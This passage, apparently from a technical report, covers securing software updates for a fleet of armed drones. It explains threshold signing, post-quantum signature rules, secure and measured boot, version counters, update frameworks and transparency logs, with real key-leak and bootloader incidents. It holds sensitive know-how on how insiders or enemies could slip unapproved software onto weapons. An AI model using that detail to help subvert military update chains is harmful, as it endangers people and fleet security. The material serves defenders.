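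The drone program's five key holders would be in the same position if they relied on a web page that the pipeline produced. Each holder should have a separate signing device that has its own screen, receives the whole file and computes the hash itself.

| The device should show | What this could reveal |
|---|---|
| Drone model and version number | A file for the wrong drone, or an old version with a known flaw |
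| The file's hash, next to the hash each rebuilder has signed | A file that someone altered during or after the build |
| The source version and the names of its authors and approvers | A change that nobody reviewed, or one that the holder wrote |
| The parts of the software that differ from the last release | A "radio fix" that also alters weapon release |

The device should compare the hashes itself, because a SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters to write out and a tired signer may check only the first few. The last row needs human judgment. A holder who expected a small change to the radio code should stop and ask why the arming software is different.

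These checks would stop a substituted file, but not a developer who had deceived the reviewers. They also become less effective with frequent use. Holders who have to approve 20 test builds a day will soon approve them without reading, so test builds should use only the test key.

### Three ways to divide control of a key

Suppose any three of the five holders must agree before the program can sign. Engineers can build this in several ways, which differ in where the complete key exists.

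The simplest design is a quorum enforced by a hardware security module (HSM). One HSM holds the whole key and signs only after three cardholders have presented their smart cards. The rule is only as strong as the HSM's software and the administrators who configure it. On some systems the three cards open a session, and the HSM then signs any number of files until somebody closes it. A program that chooses this design should require the quorum to approve each file's hash separately.

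Secret sharing splits the key itself. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points fix a quadratic curve, while two points leave it open. To share the toy signing key, 7, among five people:

- The program picks two random numbers, say 1 and 1, and forms f(x) = 7 + x + x². The key is the value at x = 0. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 11.
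- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 9. Holder 2 gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2. The other three get 8, 5 and 4.
- Any three holders can recover the key. For every quadratic, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). The first three holders therefore compute 27 − 6 + 8 = 29, which leaves 7.
- Two holders learn nothing. For each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one curve of this kind passes through their two points.

The key is vulnerable when the holders use it, because a machine has to combine their shares and holds the whole key while it does so. An insider who controls that machine can copy the key and never need the holders again. Secret sharing is therefore well suited to storing a backup of the key, but not to signing every week.

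Threshold signing produces a signature without putting the key together. Each holder's device computes part of the signature from its share of the key, and another machine combines the parts. In a toy version with three holders, the shares are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. The hash of HOLD is 6.

- The first holder computes 6¹ = 6.
- The second computes 6² = 36, which leaves 3 after division by 33.
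- The third computes 6⁴ = 1,296, which leaves 9.
- The product is 6 × 3 × 9 = 162, which leaves 30. That is the signature the whole key would have given.

This version needs all three people. Real schemes combine the idea with Shamir's curve so that any three of five will do.

| Design | Where the whole key exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HSM quorum | Always, inside the HSM and its backup | Whoever can change the HSM's rules or software |
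| Secret sharing | When the program creates the shares, and again at every use | The machine that assembles the shares |
| Threshold signing | Nowhere, if the devices also generate the key jointly | Complicated software, which may share one flaw across all the devices |
| Five separate keys, with three signatures required | There is no single key | Larger files, and every drone must enforce the rule |

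In the last design, each holder has an ordinary key, and the drone counts valid signatures from different holders. This works with any signature algorithm, and the signatures show which holders took part. It may be the best choice for a new drone. Drones already in the field that can check only one signature can get most of the same protection from threshold signing, without any change to the drone.

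### How much a 3-of-5 rule protects

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising any given holder in a year, and the five chances are independent. The probability that three or more fall is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about one in 13,000. A single key holder would have had a one-in-50 chance.

The five devices may still depend on a shared system. Suppose one administrator console can reset the holders' cards or update the software on all five devices, and it has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. That is about 130 times the risk from the holders themselves. It brings the total risk to roughly 1.01%, which is still about half the risk of relying on one person.

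The calculation also shows that money is better spent on protecting the console than on reducing each holder's risk. Halving every holder's risk, through better vetting or training, would lower the total from 1.008% to about 1.001%. Cutting the console's risk to 0.1%, perhaps by requiring two administrators from different organizations for each change, would lower the total to about 0.11%. These inputs are assumptions, and nobody has published good figures for real key holders. But the conclusion holds even if they are far off, because three independent failures are much rarer than one shared failure.

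The threshold also has to allow for absent key holders. Suppose any three of five holders can sign, and each is independently unavailable 10% of the time. Three or more will then be missing about 0.9% of the time, and the program won't be able to sign.

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance per year that enough are compromised | Share of the time that signing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
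| 3 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 8% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring three key holders looks about right. Requiring four would reduce a risk that is already much smaller than the risk from the console, and would block about one urgent fix in 12. Absences may also be less independent than the table assumes, since one attack on a base could remove several holders at once.

Losing a key share can be as bad as having one stolen. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its election because decrypting them required key shares from all three trustees, and one had lost his. The association reran the election and said it would require only two of the three shares.

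### Two keys that escaped

In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email. The key signed login tokens rather than software, but a thief can use either kind of signing key to make forgeries that look genuine. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion affected 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let the group use the key to get into business accounts as well.

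Microsoft's first explanation, in September 2023, was that a crashing computer had saved the key in a diagnostic file, which staff then moved to a less protected network. In March 2024 the company added that it had not found any such file containing the key. The board also reported that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to an outage. Replacing them on schedule would have made the stolen key useless before the attack. Engineers on a drone program would be tempted to stop for the same reason if replacing a key had once grounded part of the fleet.

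In the same year, a criminal group broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, demanded a ransom and published the company's files. The security firm Binarly reported that the files contained firmware-signing keys for 57 products and keys for Intel's Boot Guard start-up check covering 116 products. MSI could not simply revoke the Boot Guard keys, because the matching values are fixed in the computers' hardware. An HSM would probably have kept these keys out of the stolen files.

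### NSA's rules for firmware signatures

Every drone carries the public key, and an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the signing key from it without access to the holders, the HSM or the console. This applies to RSA and to elliptic curves, a more compact alternative. A 3-of-5 rule gives no protection, because the forged signature would be valid.

NSA therefore requires national security systems, which under US law include weapons, to move to a list of algorithms called CNSA 2.0. In its FAQ, NSA approves ML-DSA-87 for all signatures, including those on firmware, and two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, for firmware and software only. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) notes that the list excludes SLH-DSA, another standardized signature scheme.

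The deadlines below come from Entrust's account of the firmware rules, a March NSA presentation (Stern, 2026), and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

| Date | Requirement for national security systems |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Prefer CNSA 2.0 algorithms for signing software and firmware |
| January 1, 2027 | Use quantum-resistant algorithms in new acquisitions |
| 2030 | Use only CNSA 2.0 algorithms for signing software and firmware; have all equipment capable of the new algorithms |
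| 2031 | Have all systems quantum-resistant |

Some guides, such as Encryption Consulting's, are out of date and still give 2035 as the deadline for full compliance. Otto reports that an executive order this year moved the separate government-wide federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

Firmware is urgent because the part of a drone that checks signatures can be hard to change. NSA (2026) warned on December 2 that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and told operators to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. A drone bought next year with the wrong signature algorithm could need a new circuit board long before the end of its service life.

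### The danger of reusing a one-time key

The security of LMS and XMSS depends only on hash functions, which makes them a conservative choice. Their drawback is that each key is a large collection of one-time keys, and the signer must never use any of these twice.

A simplified one-time key shows why. The signer picks two secret numbers and hashes each one repeatedly, 32 times, to make chains A and B. The last value of each chain is public. To sign a file whose hash is m, the signer reveals the value at step m of chain A and at step 32 − m of chain B. The drone hashes each value the remaining number of times and checks that the results match the public values. Anyone can hash a revealed value to get the later values in its chain, but not the earlier ones.

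HOLD has the hash 6, so its signature reveals step 6 of A and step 26 of B. An attacker who wants to sign LAND, which has the hash 31, needs step 31 of A and step 1 of B. He can compute step 31 of A by hashing forward from step 6, but he can't reverse the hash to get from step 26 of B back to step 1.

If the same one-time key also signs STAY, which has the hash 32, that signature reveals step 0 of B. The attacker can then forge a valid signature for LAND without stealing a key or deceiving a signer, by moving forward one step on B and taking the value for A from HOLD's signature.

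Reuse of one-time keys is usually accidental. An HSM must keep a record, called its state, of which one-time keys it has used. If the HSM fails after 52 signatures and staff restore a backup made after 40, its next 12 signatures will reuse keys. Two HSMs with copies of the same signing key will also reuse one-time keys if they lose contact with each other. Entrust identifies backup across paired HSMs as a problem. Encryption Consulting says NSA grants no waivers from the requirement for validated HSMs and strict tracking.

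The encrypted copy in step 4 of the ceremony is therefore wrong for an LMS key. The program should instead create a different key in each HSM and have the drones accept both. It should also choose a size that allows enough signatures. An LMS key with 1,024 one-time keys would run out just short of 20 years of weekly releases, which need 1,040. The next standard size has 32,768.

ML-DSA has no state to lose, so it suits a program that signs often from several sites. LMS fits a root key that signs a few times a year under supervision. NSA permits LMS only for firmware signing, so the program would have to confirm that NSA counts approving a firmware-signing key as firmware signing.

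### What the December 2026 findings mean for signatures

Mathematical weaknesses in current cryptography are now a concern alongside quantum computers. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the first half of 2027.

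The statement doesn't include the names of the weak algorithms, the cost of an attack, or any report of a forged signature, so a drone program can't tell from it whether its current signatures are safe.

Specialists have tried to infer more from the advisory NSA issued three days earlier. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. NSA told operators to look for these curves but not RSA, and it still accepts 3,072-bit RSA and the larger curve P-384 for root keys. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same two options.

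Garrett (2026) reports in *What do we do with keys?* that the makers of Chrome and Firefox have announced moves away from P-256, the most common 256-bit curve. Chrome will stop trusting P-256 for certificates used to verify other certificates, but will still trust 2,048-bit RSA there, although experts had rated it as weaker. This makes Valsorda's reading the more likely one, although the cost of an attack is still unknown.

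A drone that follows NSA's older rules should already use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA. Its commercial parts, such as a radio or a camera with its own firmware, may well use P-256, so the program should start by listing every signature check on the drone and at the ground station. If an old HSM lacks the new algorithms, the program should not move its keys into ordinary files. Garrett argues similarly that, with security chips in computers, a weaker key in hardware may be safer than a strong one on a disk, as long as breaking the weaker key is harder than extracting the strong one. For an armed fleet, that argument holds only in the short term, because a hostile state could devote large resources to breaking the weaker key.

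The new algorithms also carry some risk. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. Around the start of December, the company published further results on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. They include no practical attack, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, according to Otto. The joint statement says the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work. The HAWK and ML-DSA results favor LMS for any key that the program can't replace later, but they are not a reason to stay with the old algorithms.

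Signatures have one advantage over encryption here. An enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them in ten years, but a forged signature works only on a drone that still trusts the old key. Hurst points out that adding a new key does not help while the old one remains. If 1,900 of the 2,000 drones have dropped the old public key, an attacker who can forge its signatures can still load software onto the other 100.

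## Making the vehicle refuse unapproved software

A drone checks an update's signature when the file arrives. Anyone who can reach the drone's storage afterward, perhaps through a maintenance cable, could still replace the installed software. Secure boot protects against this by checking signatures again every time the drone starts.

### Secure boot, stage by stage

A computer starts by running a very small program, which loads a larger one, which loads a larger one still. In secure boot, each program verifies the next before running it. The first program has nothing before it to verify it, so the device has to trust it without a check. Engineers call it the root of trust. *T-Edge* (2024), a research paper on secure embedded computers, describes a common arrangement, which on the example drone would work like this:

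1. When the power comes on, the processor runs its boot ROM, start-up code that the chip's manufacturer fixed in the silicon and that nobody can change.
2. The boot ROM loads the first bootloader (a program that prepares the memory and other hardware), which comes with a public key and a signature. It hashes the key and compares the result with a hash that the factory burned into the chip. A SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes, much less than most keys.
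3. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the public key to check the bootloader's signature.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system's signature and starts it.
5. The operating system checks the flight application. In the toy example, that is the word HOLD with the signature 30. If someone has changed the stored word to LAND, the check fails and the application doesn't start.

One unchecked step breaks the chain of trust, and designers most often neglect the later steps. A Linux system must also check the modules it loads into its kernel. In March 2026, Reproducible Builds described a proposal to check these modules by hash instead of by signature. One developer argued that this would be much simpler, and simpler checking code has fewer places for flaws.

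Such flaws matter because every later stage depends on the flawed one. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), a paper on computing with encrypted data, notes that designers expect the code in the chain to be free of bugs, which is hard to achieve in an operating system. Secure boot also checks software only at start-up, so it won't detect an attacker exploiting a flaw in the flight application by radio while the drone is flying.

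### Blocking old versions

The signature on an old release stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in that release, so an insider could load last year's release and exploit the flaw.

A version counter prevents this. Each release carries a security number, and the drone refuses any release whose number is below the drone's counter. Software must not be able to reset the counter, so many chips store it in a row of tiny fuses that they can burn but never restore. Burning one fuse for every weekly release would use up 64 fuses in about 15 months. If the drone burned one only after a release that fixed a serious flaw, perhaps three times a year, they would last about 21 years.

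The counter also creates a new way to do damage, because a release that moved it straight to 64 would use up every fuse, and the program could never again block an old version. The drone should therefore move its counter only one step at a time, and only after the new software has started properly. The counter also makes going back to an older release more work, because the program may have to re-sign the old code with a higher number.

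### Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot stops the drone when a check fails. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that measured boot records what ran but does not stop anything. Each boot stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to a protected store, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a small security chip or a protected program that does the same job.

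The TPM doesn't keep a simple list. It mixes each new hash into a running value. A toy version doubles the old value, adds the new hash, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

- The bootloader has the hash 5, so the value becomes 5.
- The operating system has the hash 9, so the value becomes 2 × 5 + 9 = 19.
- HOLD has the hash 6, so the value becomes 2 × 19 + 6 = 44, which leaves 11.

If LAND replaces HOLD, the last step gives 2 × 19 + 31 = 69, which leaves 3. Software can add to the value but can't reset it until the next restart. In this toy example, LAND could send one more number to get from 3 back to 11, but with a real hash function, finding such a number is infeasible.

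The drone can then prove to its ground station what software it is running, which is called remote attestation. The station sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the running value, using a key that stays inside the TPM. The random number stops an altered drone from replaying an old report. The station checks the signature and looks for the value on a list of approved ones. If either check fails, the station can withhold the mission.

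This can catch an attack that secure boot misses. If an insider steals the signing key and signs LAND, the drone accepts it, but the ground station finds 3 instead of the expected 11. The protection depends on someone outside the pipeline keeping the list, ideally with hashes taken directly from the independent rebuilders.

Many small chips have no TPM. DICE, a design from an industry group, gives them a cheaper form of attestation. At start-up, fixed code combines a secret unique to the chip with the hash of the first program. It gives that program the result as its own secret, then blocks access to the original secret until the next restart. Each program does the same for the one after it. A drone with altered software ends up with different secrets, so it can't sign reports as the approved version. The design is simple enough to check mathematically, and *TPMSpy* (2026), a study of how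 to test measured boot, cites an implementation that researchers have formally verified.

The TPM records only the hashes that software sends it, so a compromised first stage can defeat attestation by reporting the hash of a clean program and running a different one. Administrators also tend to confuse these protections. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) warns that a computer can have a working TPM and an encrypted disk while secure boot is switched off.

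### Protection, detection and recovery

An insider who couldn't get LAND past the signature checks might still ground 2,000 drones by corrupting their stored software, because a drone that refuses bad software may have no other software to run.

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by NIST as Special Publication 800-193, recommends that a device protect its firmware from unauthorized changes, detect any that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly and securely. The firmware supplier AMI summarizes three grades of device based on these guidelines. A "protected" device blocks changes but may be unable to repair itself. A "recoverable" device detects corruption and restores itself. A "resilient" device meets all the guidelines.

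To recover from corrupted software, the drone needs a second signed copy stored where the running software can't write to it. If the main copy fails its check, the bootloader restores it from the second. The drone has to check the second copy too, or an intruder could corrupt the first and put his own software in the second. The program must also update the second copy from time to time, because the version counter will eventually block an outdated copy.

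### Requiring signatures from several organizations

A drone could require each release to be signed by the vendor that built the software, the government office that checked it, and the unit that will fly the drone. The drone would hold a public key for each signer. The five key holders in the example fleet all belong to one program and may rely on the same evidence, whereas separate organizations can each gather their own.

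| What goes wrong | Vendor's signature only | Vendor and government | Vendor, government and unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the vendor's pipeline and signing key | Drone accepts the file | Drone rejects it, if the government rebuilds the source before signing | Same as with two |
| The vendor's pipeline is compromised and the government signs whatever the vendor sends | Drone accepts the file | Drone accepts it | Drone accepts it, unless the unit happens to refuse |
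| Someone sends a genuine update in the middle of an operation | Drone accepts it | Drone accepts it | Drone waits for the unit |
| Reviewers in both organizations miss harmful code | Drone accepts it | Drone accepts it | Drone accepts it |

The government's signature adds the most protection, but only if the government office rebuilds the software itself before signing. If the office only checks the vendor's signature, its own signature adds delay and almost no protection.

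The unit can't judge the code. Its signature would control when an update is installed and on which drones, giving the commander a technical veto that current policy doesn't provide. The unit's key would be the easiest of the three to lose or capture, so it should never be enough by itself to authorize an update. The government would also need a way to replace it.

An insider at the vendor might try to remove the three-signature rule with an update. To prevent this, the rule must be in the drone's boot ROM, or in a bootloader that nobody can replace without all three signatures. Some boot ROMs can check only one signature. For those, the government could hold the bootloader's signing key itself, change the bootloader rarely, and have the bootloader require three signatures for all other software.

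### Costs in memory, start-up time and repair

The signatures need little space. The post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-87 uses signatures of 4,627 bytes and public keys of 2,592 bytes. Three of each take about 22 kilobytes, or roughly 1% of the storage on a flight computer with 2 megabytes. The recovery copy of the firmware is a bigger problem. If the firmware takes up 1.2 megabytes, two copies won't fit, and the drone needs another memory chip.

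Start-up time probably matters little on the ground. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024) measured start-up times on university computers and found no significant increase from basic secure boot. A drone's processor is slower. If it hashes 50 megabytes a second, it needs four seconds to check 200 megabytes of software, and a drone that restarts in the air may crash in that time. Designers can put the flight controls on a separate small processor that checks its own software in a fraction of a second. They may also be tempted to skip checks, and NSA notes that PCs in fast start-up modes may leave some components unchecked.

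In a war, the biggest drawback of refusing unapproved software is probably that it makes repairs harder. A mechanic can't fit a spare flight computer unless someone has already burned the right key hash into it, and a unit can't load a fix its own programmers wrote until the fix is signed. The program can ease this by stocking prepared spares and answering signature requests around the clock. It also has to choose how many master keys to use. Giving each drone its own limits the damage from a stolen key, but changing the trusted keys then takes 2,000 signatures, one per drone, instead of a single signature.

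### PKfail and other failures

The best-documented failures come from UEFI Secure Boot, the form of secure boot used in PCs and servers. Ground stations probably use it, even if the drones don't. Whoever holds its master key, called the platform key, can change which keys control two lists, one of software the computer may start and one of software it must block.

In PKfail, manufacturers sold computers with platform keys meant only for testing, whose certificates were labeled "DO NOT TRUST". In January 2023 someone published the private half of one such key on GitHub, where it remained until June. Anyone who copied it could bypass secure boot on the affected models.

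*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes the security firm Binarly's search of 80,000 firmware images. About 10% of the images used test keys, and the search found 22 different test keys. When Binarly let the public upload firmware for checking, 1,258 of 12,662 images used test keys. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) lists medical devices, cash machines and voting machines among the affected products. These figures count firmware versions, so they don't measure the share of computers in use that were vulnerable.

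The problem had been public since 2016, according to the timeline in Binarly's original report, but manufacturers kept shipping test keys for another eight years. After Binarly publicized the problem's scale in July 2024, the number of affected devices fell sharply, and by May 2025 the researchers had found none among that year's releases. A drone program could have caught the mistake in minutes by reading the key's name on a few new machines, the kind of acceptance test NSA recommends.

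CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, points owners of devices affected by PKfail to a tool that replaces the platform key. Boot Guard keys like those stolen from MSI are harder to replace because their hashes are fixed in the hardware. A 2022 leak also exposed Boot Guard keys for Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel products, and in 2025 the laptop maker Clevo leaked two in a firmware update package. Matrosov and Pagani found that companies were still releasing firmware in 2025 that relied on leaked keys. A drone's chip should therefore have room for several key hashes and a fuse to disable each one.

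Signed software with flaws has caused just as much trouble. BootHole, disclosed in 2020, was a flaw in a bootloader that most versions of Linux use. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in a Windows bootloader. In both cases the flawed bootloaders had valid signatures, and the remedy was to add their hashes to the list of blocked software. NSA reports that many devices didn't have enough memory for all the hashes that BlackLotus required, and some older devices had the same problem with BootHole. The developers of Shim, a small program that helps Linux start under secure boot, calculated that the BootHole entries alone used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes usually available. They then introduced version counters, which can block every older version with one number.

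Even a short blocklist protects a device only if the device receives it. In July 2024 Microsoft blocked some flawed start-up software, but the industry body that distributes the list to other suppliers left those entries out. Computers that relied on that version stayed exposed for about six months, although the flaw was publicly known.

Repairs can also fail repeatedly. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) describes a flaw in how some Supermicro servers check new firmware for their management chips. Supermicro needed a year and three rounds of fixes because the researchers bypassed the first two. The company didn't replace the signing keys afterward, so the flawed versions still have valid signatures, though other changes currently prevent anyone from reinstalling them.

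According to the same slides, 98% of PC and server firmware released in 2025 had at least one high-severity flaw. Binarly sells tools that find such flaws, and not all of the flaws would let an attacker past secure boot. A drone runs much less code than a PC, so its firmware may be less likely to have such a flaw, but far fewer outsiders have examined it.

### Debug ports, captured drones and untrusted chips

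Chip makers include a debug port so that engineers can read and change a processor's memory while it runs. On a fielded drone, an open debug port lets anyone with the right cable bypass secure boot. The factory should close the port permanently by burning a fuse, or lock it with a different password for each drone. Many programs will prefer the lock, because permanent closure also stops their own engineers from using the port to investigate a faulty drone.

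An enemy will capture some of the drones, and the design should assume that he can eventually read everything in them. The public keys won't help him, but if all 2,000 drones shared a secret, one captured drone would reveal it for the whole fleet. Each drone should therefore have its own secrets, and the ground stations should stop accepting reports from any drone that goes missing.

Someone holding a drone can also interfere with its processor. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) studies attacks on drones running PX4, an open-source autopilot. The attacks briefly disturb the flight controller's power supply, which can make the processor execute an instruction wrongly. After a serious fault, PX4 by default holds position so the pilot can step in, then takes a final action such as returning or landing. Both that response and a signature check depend on the processor working correctly. These attacks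 need physical access to each drone, so they can't spread through a fleet as a signed update can.

Secure boot can't reveal a chip sabotaged by its supplier, because the boot ROM is the one part that nothing checks. Honest suppliers make serious mistakes too. Google's researchers found that AMD had protected the internal updates for several generations of its processors with an example key printed in a NIST publication, which let the researchers forge updates that the processors accepted. Buying from a trusted country lowers the risk of sabotage but doesn't prevent such mistakes. The program can limit the damage by using a chip from a different supplier in the arming computer.

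### What US rules require, and older hardware

Public US rules cover where a drone comes from in more detail than how it starts up. The Pentagon keeps a list of approved commercial drones called Blue UAS. Its innovation unit handed the list over to its contract management agency in December 2025, according to DIU (2025). Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors* reports that assessors identify the country of origin of critical components, software and firmware. A similar industry program, Green UAS, examines "product and device security" and the company's security practices, according to HSToday's *AUVSI Launches Cybersecurity Certification Program for Commercial Drones*. A buyer can't tell from such broad categories whether a listed drone refuses unsigned software.

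Some small drones need even less scrutiny. *Army CIO Issues Interim Cybersecurity Guidance for Small UAS Operations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Army drones of up to 55 pounds need no formal authorization if they never connect to Army networks and meet the other requirements. That protects the networks, but a standalone drone could still be loaded with unapproved software.

Ordinary computers have had clearer rules. A 2014 Pentagon instruction called for a TPM in new servers, laptops and phones where the Pentagon's security guides required one and the technology was available. NIST's general catalog of security controls includes one for verifying the start-up process, but none of NIST's three standard sets of controls contains it, so an agency has to add it. Weapons programs use different sets, which may be stricter. NIST's guidelines on protection, detection and recovery are advice unless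 a contract makes them binding. A drone program that wants secure boot should therefore write it into the contract, along with the version counter, the locked debug port and the room for replacement keys.

There appears to be no public count of US weapons that lack secure boot. The number is probably large, because many weapons still in service use processors chosen before secure boot was common. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had routinely found mission-critical weaknesses of all kinds in nearly every weapon then under development. On December 3, Bernstein (2026), in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, reported that defense leaders were still working to secure legacy hardware.

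Cheap new hardware can have the same gap. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (2026) describes an inexpensive phone whose processor, the Allwinner A64, has a boot ROM that can't verify signatures. The phone therefore runs its bootloader unverified, although the bootloader can check the later stages.

No update can fix this, because the fix would have to change the boot ROM. The program could replace the flight computer, or add a small chip that checks the stored software before it lets the processor start. The extra chip would cost $600,000 for the fleet, assuming $300 per drone including labor. If neither is practical, the program can lock the maintenance port and have two people compare the installed software's hash with the approved one after every repair. This works only if they follow the procedure and read the hash with equipment that doesn't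 rely on the drone's own software.

### Approved software can still do harm

A root of trust enforces the signers' decision but can't detect a bad one. If the vendor, the government and the unit all sign LAND, every stage of secure boot passes. The TPM's value, 3, is on the approved list, so the ground station clears the drone to fly.

Approved software will also carry out harmful commands. ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million vehicles. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) uses simulations to investigate how ordinary control commands could redirect a drone in flight without changing its firmware. A drone diverted this way would still correctly report that it was running approved software.

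## Rolling out, limiting and reversing an update

After the signers approve a release, the drone program still has to decide which drones get it, in what order, and how to reverse it if it turns out to be bad. These decisions can limit the damage from harmful code that every earlier check missed, but carrying them out depends on servers and command channels that an attacker can misuse without a signing key.

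### The Update Framework's roles and thresholds

An intruder who controls the update server can choose which releases the drones see, though he can't forge one. He might offer an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw, or withhold a new one that fixes the flaw. Version counters on the drone block many old releases, but they don't stop him from withholding new ones.

The Update Framework deals with both problems by dividing the server's authority among four roles. Each role signs a short file that the drone reads before it downloads any software.

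| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved artifact | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file, with a short expiry | Online, so that a machine can renew it automatically |

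The drone program could require three of its five key holders for the root and targets files, and a single automated key for the timestamp. Suppose the timestamp expires after a day and the drones have release 52. An intruder on the server who has no keys could try several things:

- **Replaying old software.** He offers the files for release 40. Each drone remembers the version numbers it last saw and refuses lower ones.
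- **Withholding new software.** He keeps offering the files for release 52 after release 53 comes out. Within a day the timestamp expires, and the drone reports that it may be missing an update. It still doesn't have release 53, because anyone who controls the connection can block a download.
- **Mixing versions.** He combines new flight software with old radio software. The snapshot file fixes which versions belong together, so the drone rejects the combination.

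The intruder may well get the timestamp key too, since it is on an online machine. He could then hide release 53 for longer, but only until the snapshot file expires. He still couldn't make a drone install anything the targets role hadn't approved. He could also raise the timestamp's version number so far that genuine files look out of date. To recover, the root key holders replace the timestamp key, and each drone then discards the inflated number.

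The root keys can also change. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. A drone stored in a container for four years downloads every root file it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before. If an attacker gets enough root keys to meet the threshold, the framework's specification advises assuming that he has already installed malware and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible."

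Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes the regular renewals as the framework's most controversial part, because they address a narrow threat. The threat is broader for armed drones, since an enemy who has found a flaw gains from every day the fix is delayed. But the expiry time has to allow for the slowest delivery. If a courier needs five days to carry files across an air gap to a base, a one-day timestamp will always arrive expired. A two-week limit would work there, but it would let an intruder hide an update for up to two weeks.

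The framework lets the device's designers decide what happens after a timestamp expires. A drone should probably warn its operators and keep flying. If it grounded itself, an enemy could disable it just by cutting off its access to the server.

Uptane, which *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls the current industry standard for updating cars, adapts the framework to vehicles. One repository lists all approved software, and another, called the Director, specifies which approved software each vehicle should install. A vehicle installs an update only if the two repositories agree. Each onboard computer also signs a report of the software it is running, so the manufacturer knows which version each vehicle has. In a drone fleet, an insider who controlled the Director couldn't introduce unapproved software but could still choose which approved release each drone gets.

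### Transparency logs

An insider who gets harmful software signed may send it to only three of the 2,000 drones, so that fewer people have a chance to notice. A transparency log, which is a list of releases that people can add to but never edit, makes such a delivery visible as long as the drones refuse any release that isn't on it.

Google has used such a log for its production Android apps released since May 1, 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". It lists stolen keys and insider attacks among the things a log can expose. davek's *Binaries Under Doormats* adds secret court orders that force a company to send one user a backdoor. A country that buys foreign drones might worry that the manufacturer's government could order the same thing done to its drones.

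The toy rule from measured boot (double the old value, add the new hash, keep the remainder after dividing by 33) can also show how a log works. A log of releases with the hashes 5, 9 and 6 (HOLD) again has the value 11. The insider who wants three drones to install LAND has two options:

- He can add LAND to the log that everyone uses. The value becomes 2 × 11 + 31 = 53, which leaves 20, and anyone who checks the log sees a release that nobody announced.
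- He can show the three drones a separate log, with LAND in place of HOLD. Their log has the value 3, while everyone else's has 11.

The separate log is called a split view, and preventing it was an explicit security goal of *Contour* (2017), a system for logging software releases. The two groups could expose it by comparing values, but *Fortress* (2026) points out that if they communicate through the server they are trying to audit, the server's operator can alter their messages.

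The usual solution is to have witnesses, separate organizations that each sign the log's latest value after checking that it extends the last value they signed. The drone program could ask a test organization, an inspector's office and the command that flies the drones to act as witnesses, and have every drone require signatures from two of them. A drone can check that a release is included without the whole log, because real logs arrange their hashes in a tree. In a log of 1,040 releases (20 years of weekly updates), the proof takes at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes.

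An enemy could learn from a public log how often the force updates its drones and perhaps that it is rushing out a fix. An internal log avoids this and gives most of the protection of a public one, as long as the same administrators don't run the log and all its witnesses. The log should also record which drones each release is for. Otherwise an insider could log a harmful release as a test build and send it to a unit in the field.

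The log helps only if someone reads it, and *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) relies on monitoring services to find targeted backdoors in the logged software. An insider can also write one release for the whole fleet that misbehaves only on devices with three specific serial numbers. The log would then contain one ordinary entry, and only a reviewer of the source code might find the problem.

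### Attacks on drone makers' update servers

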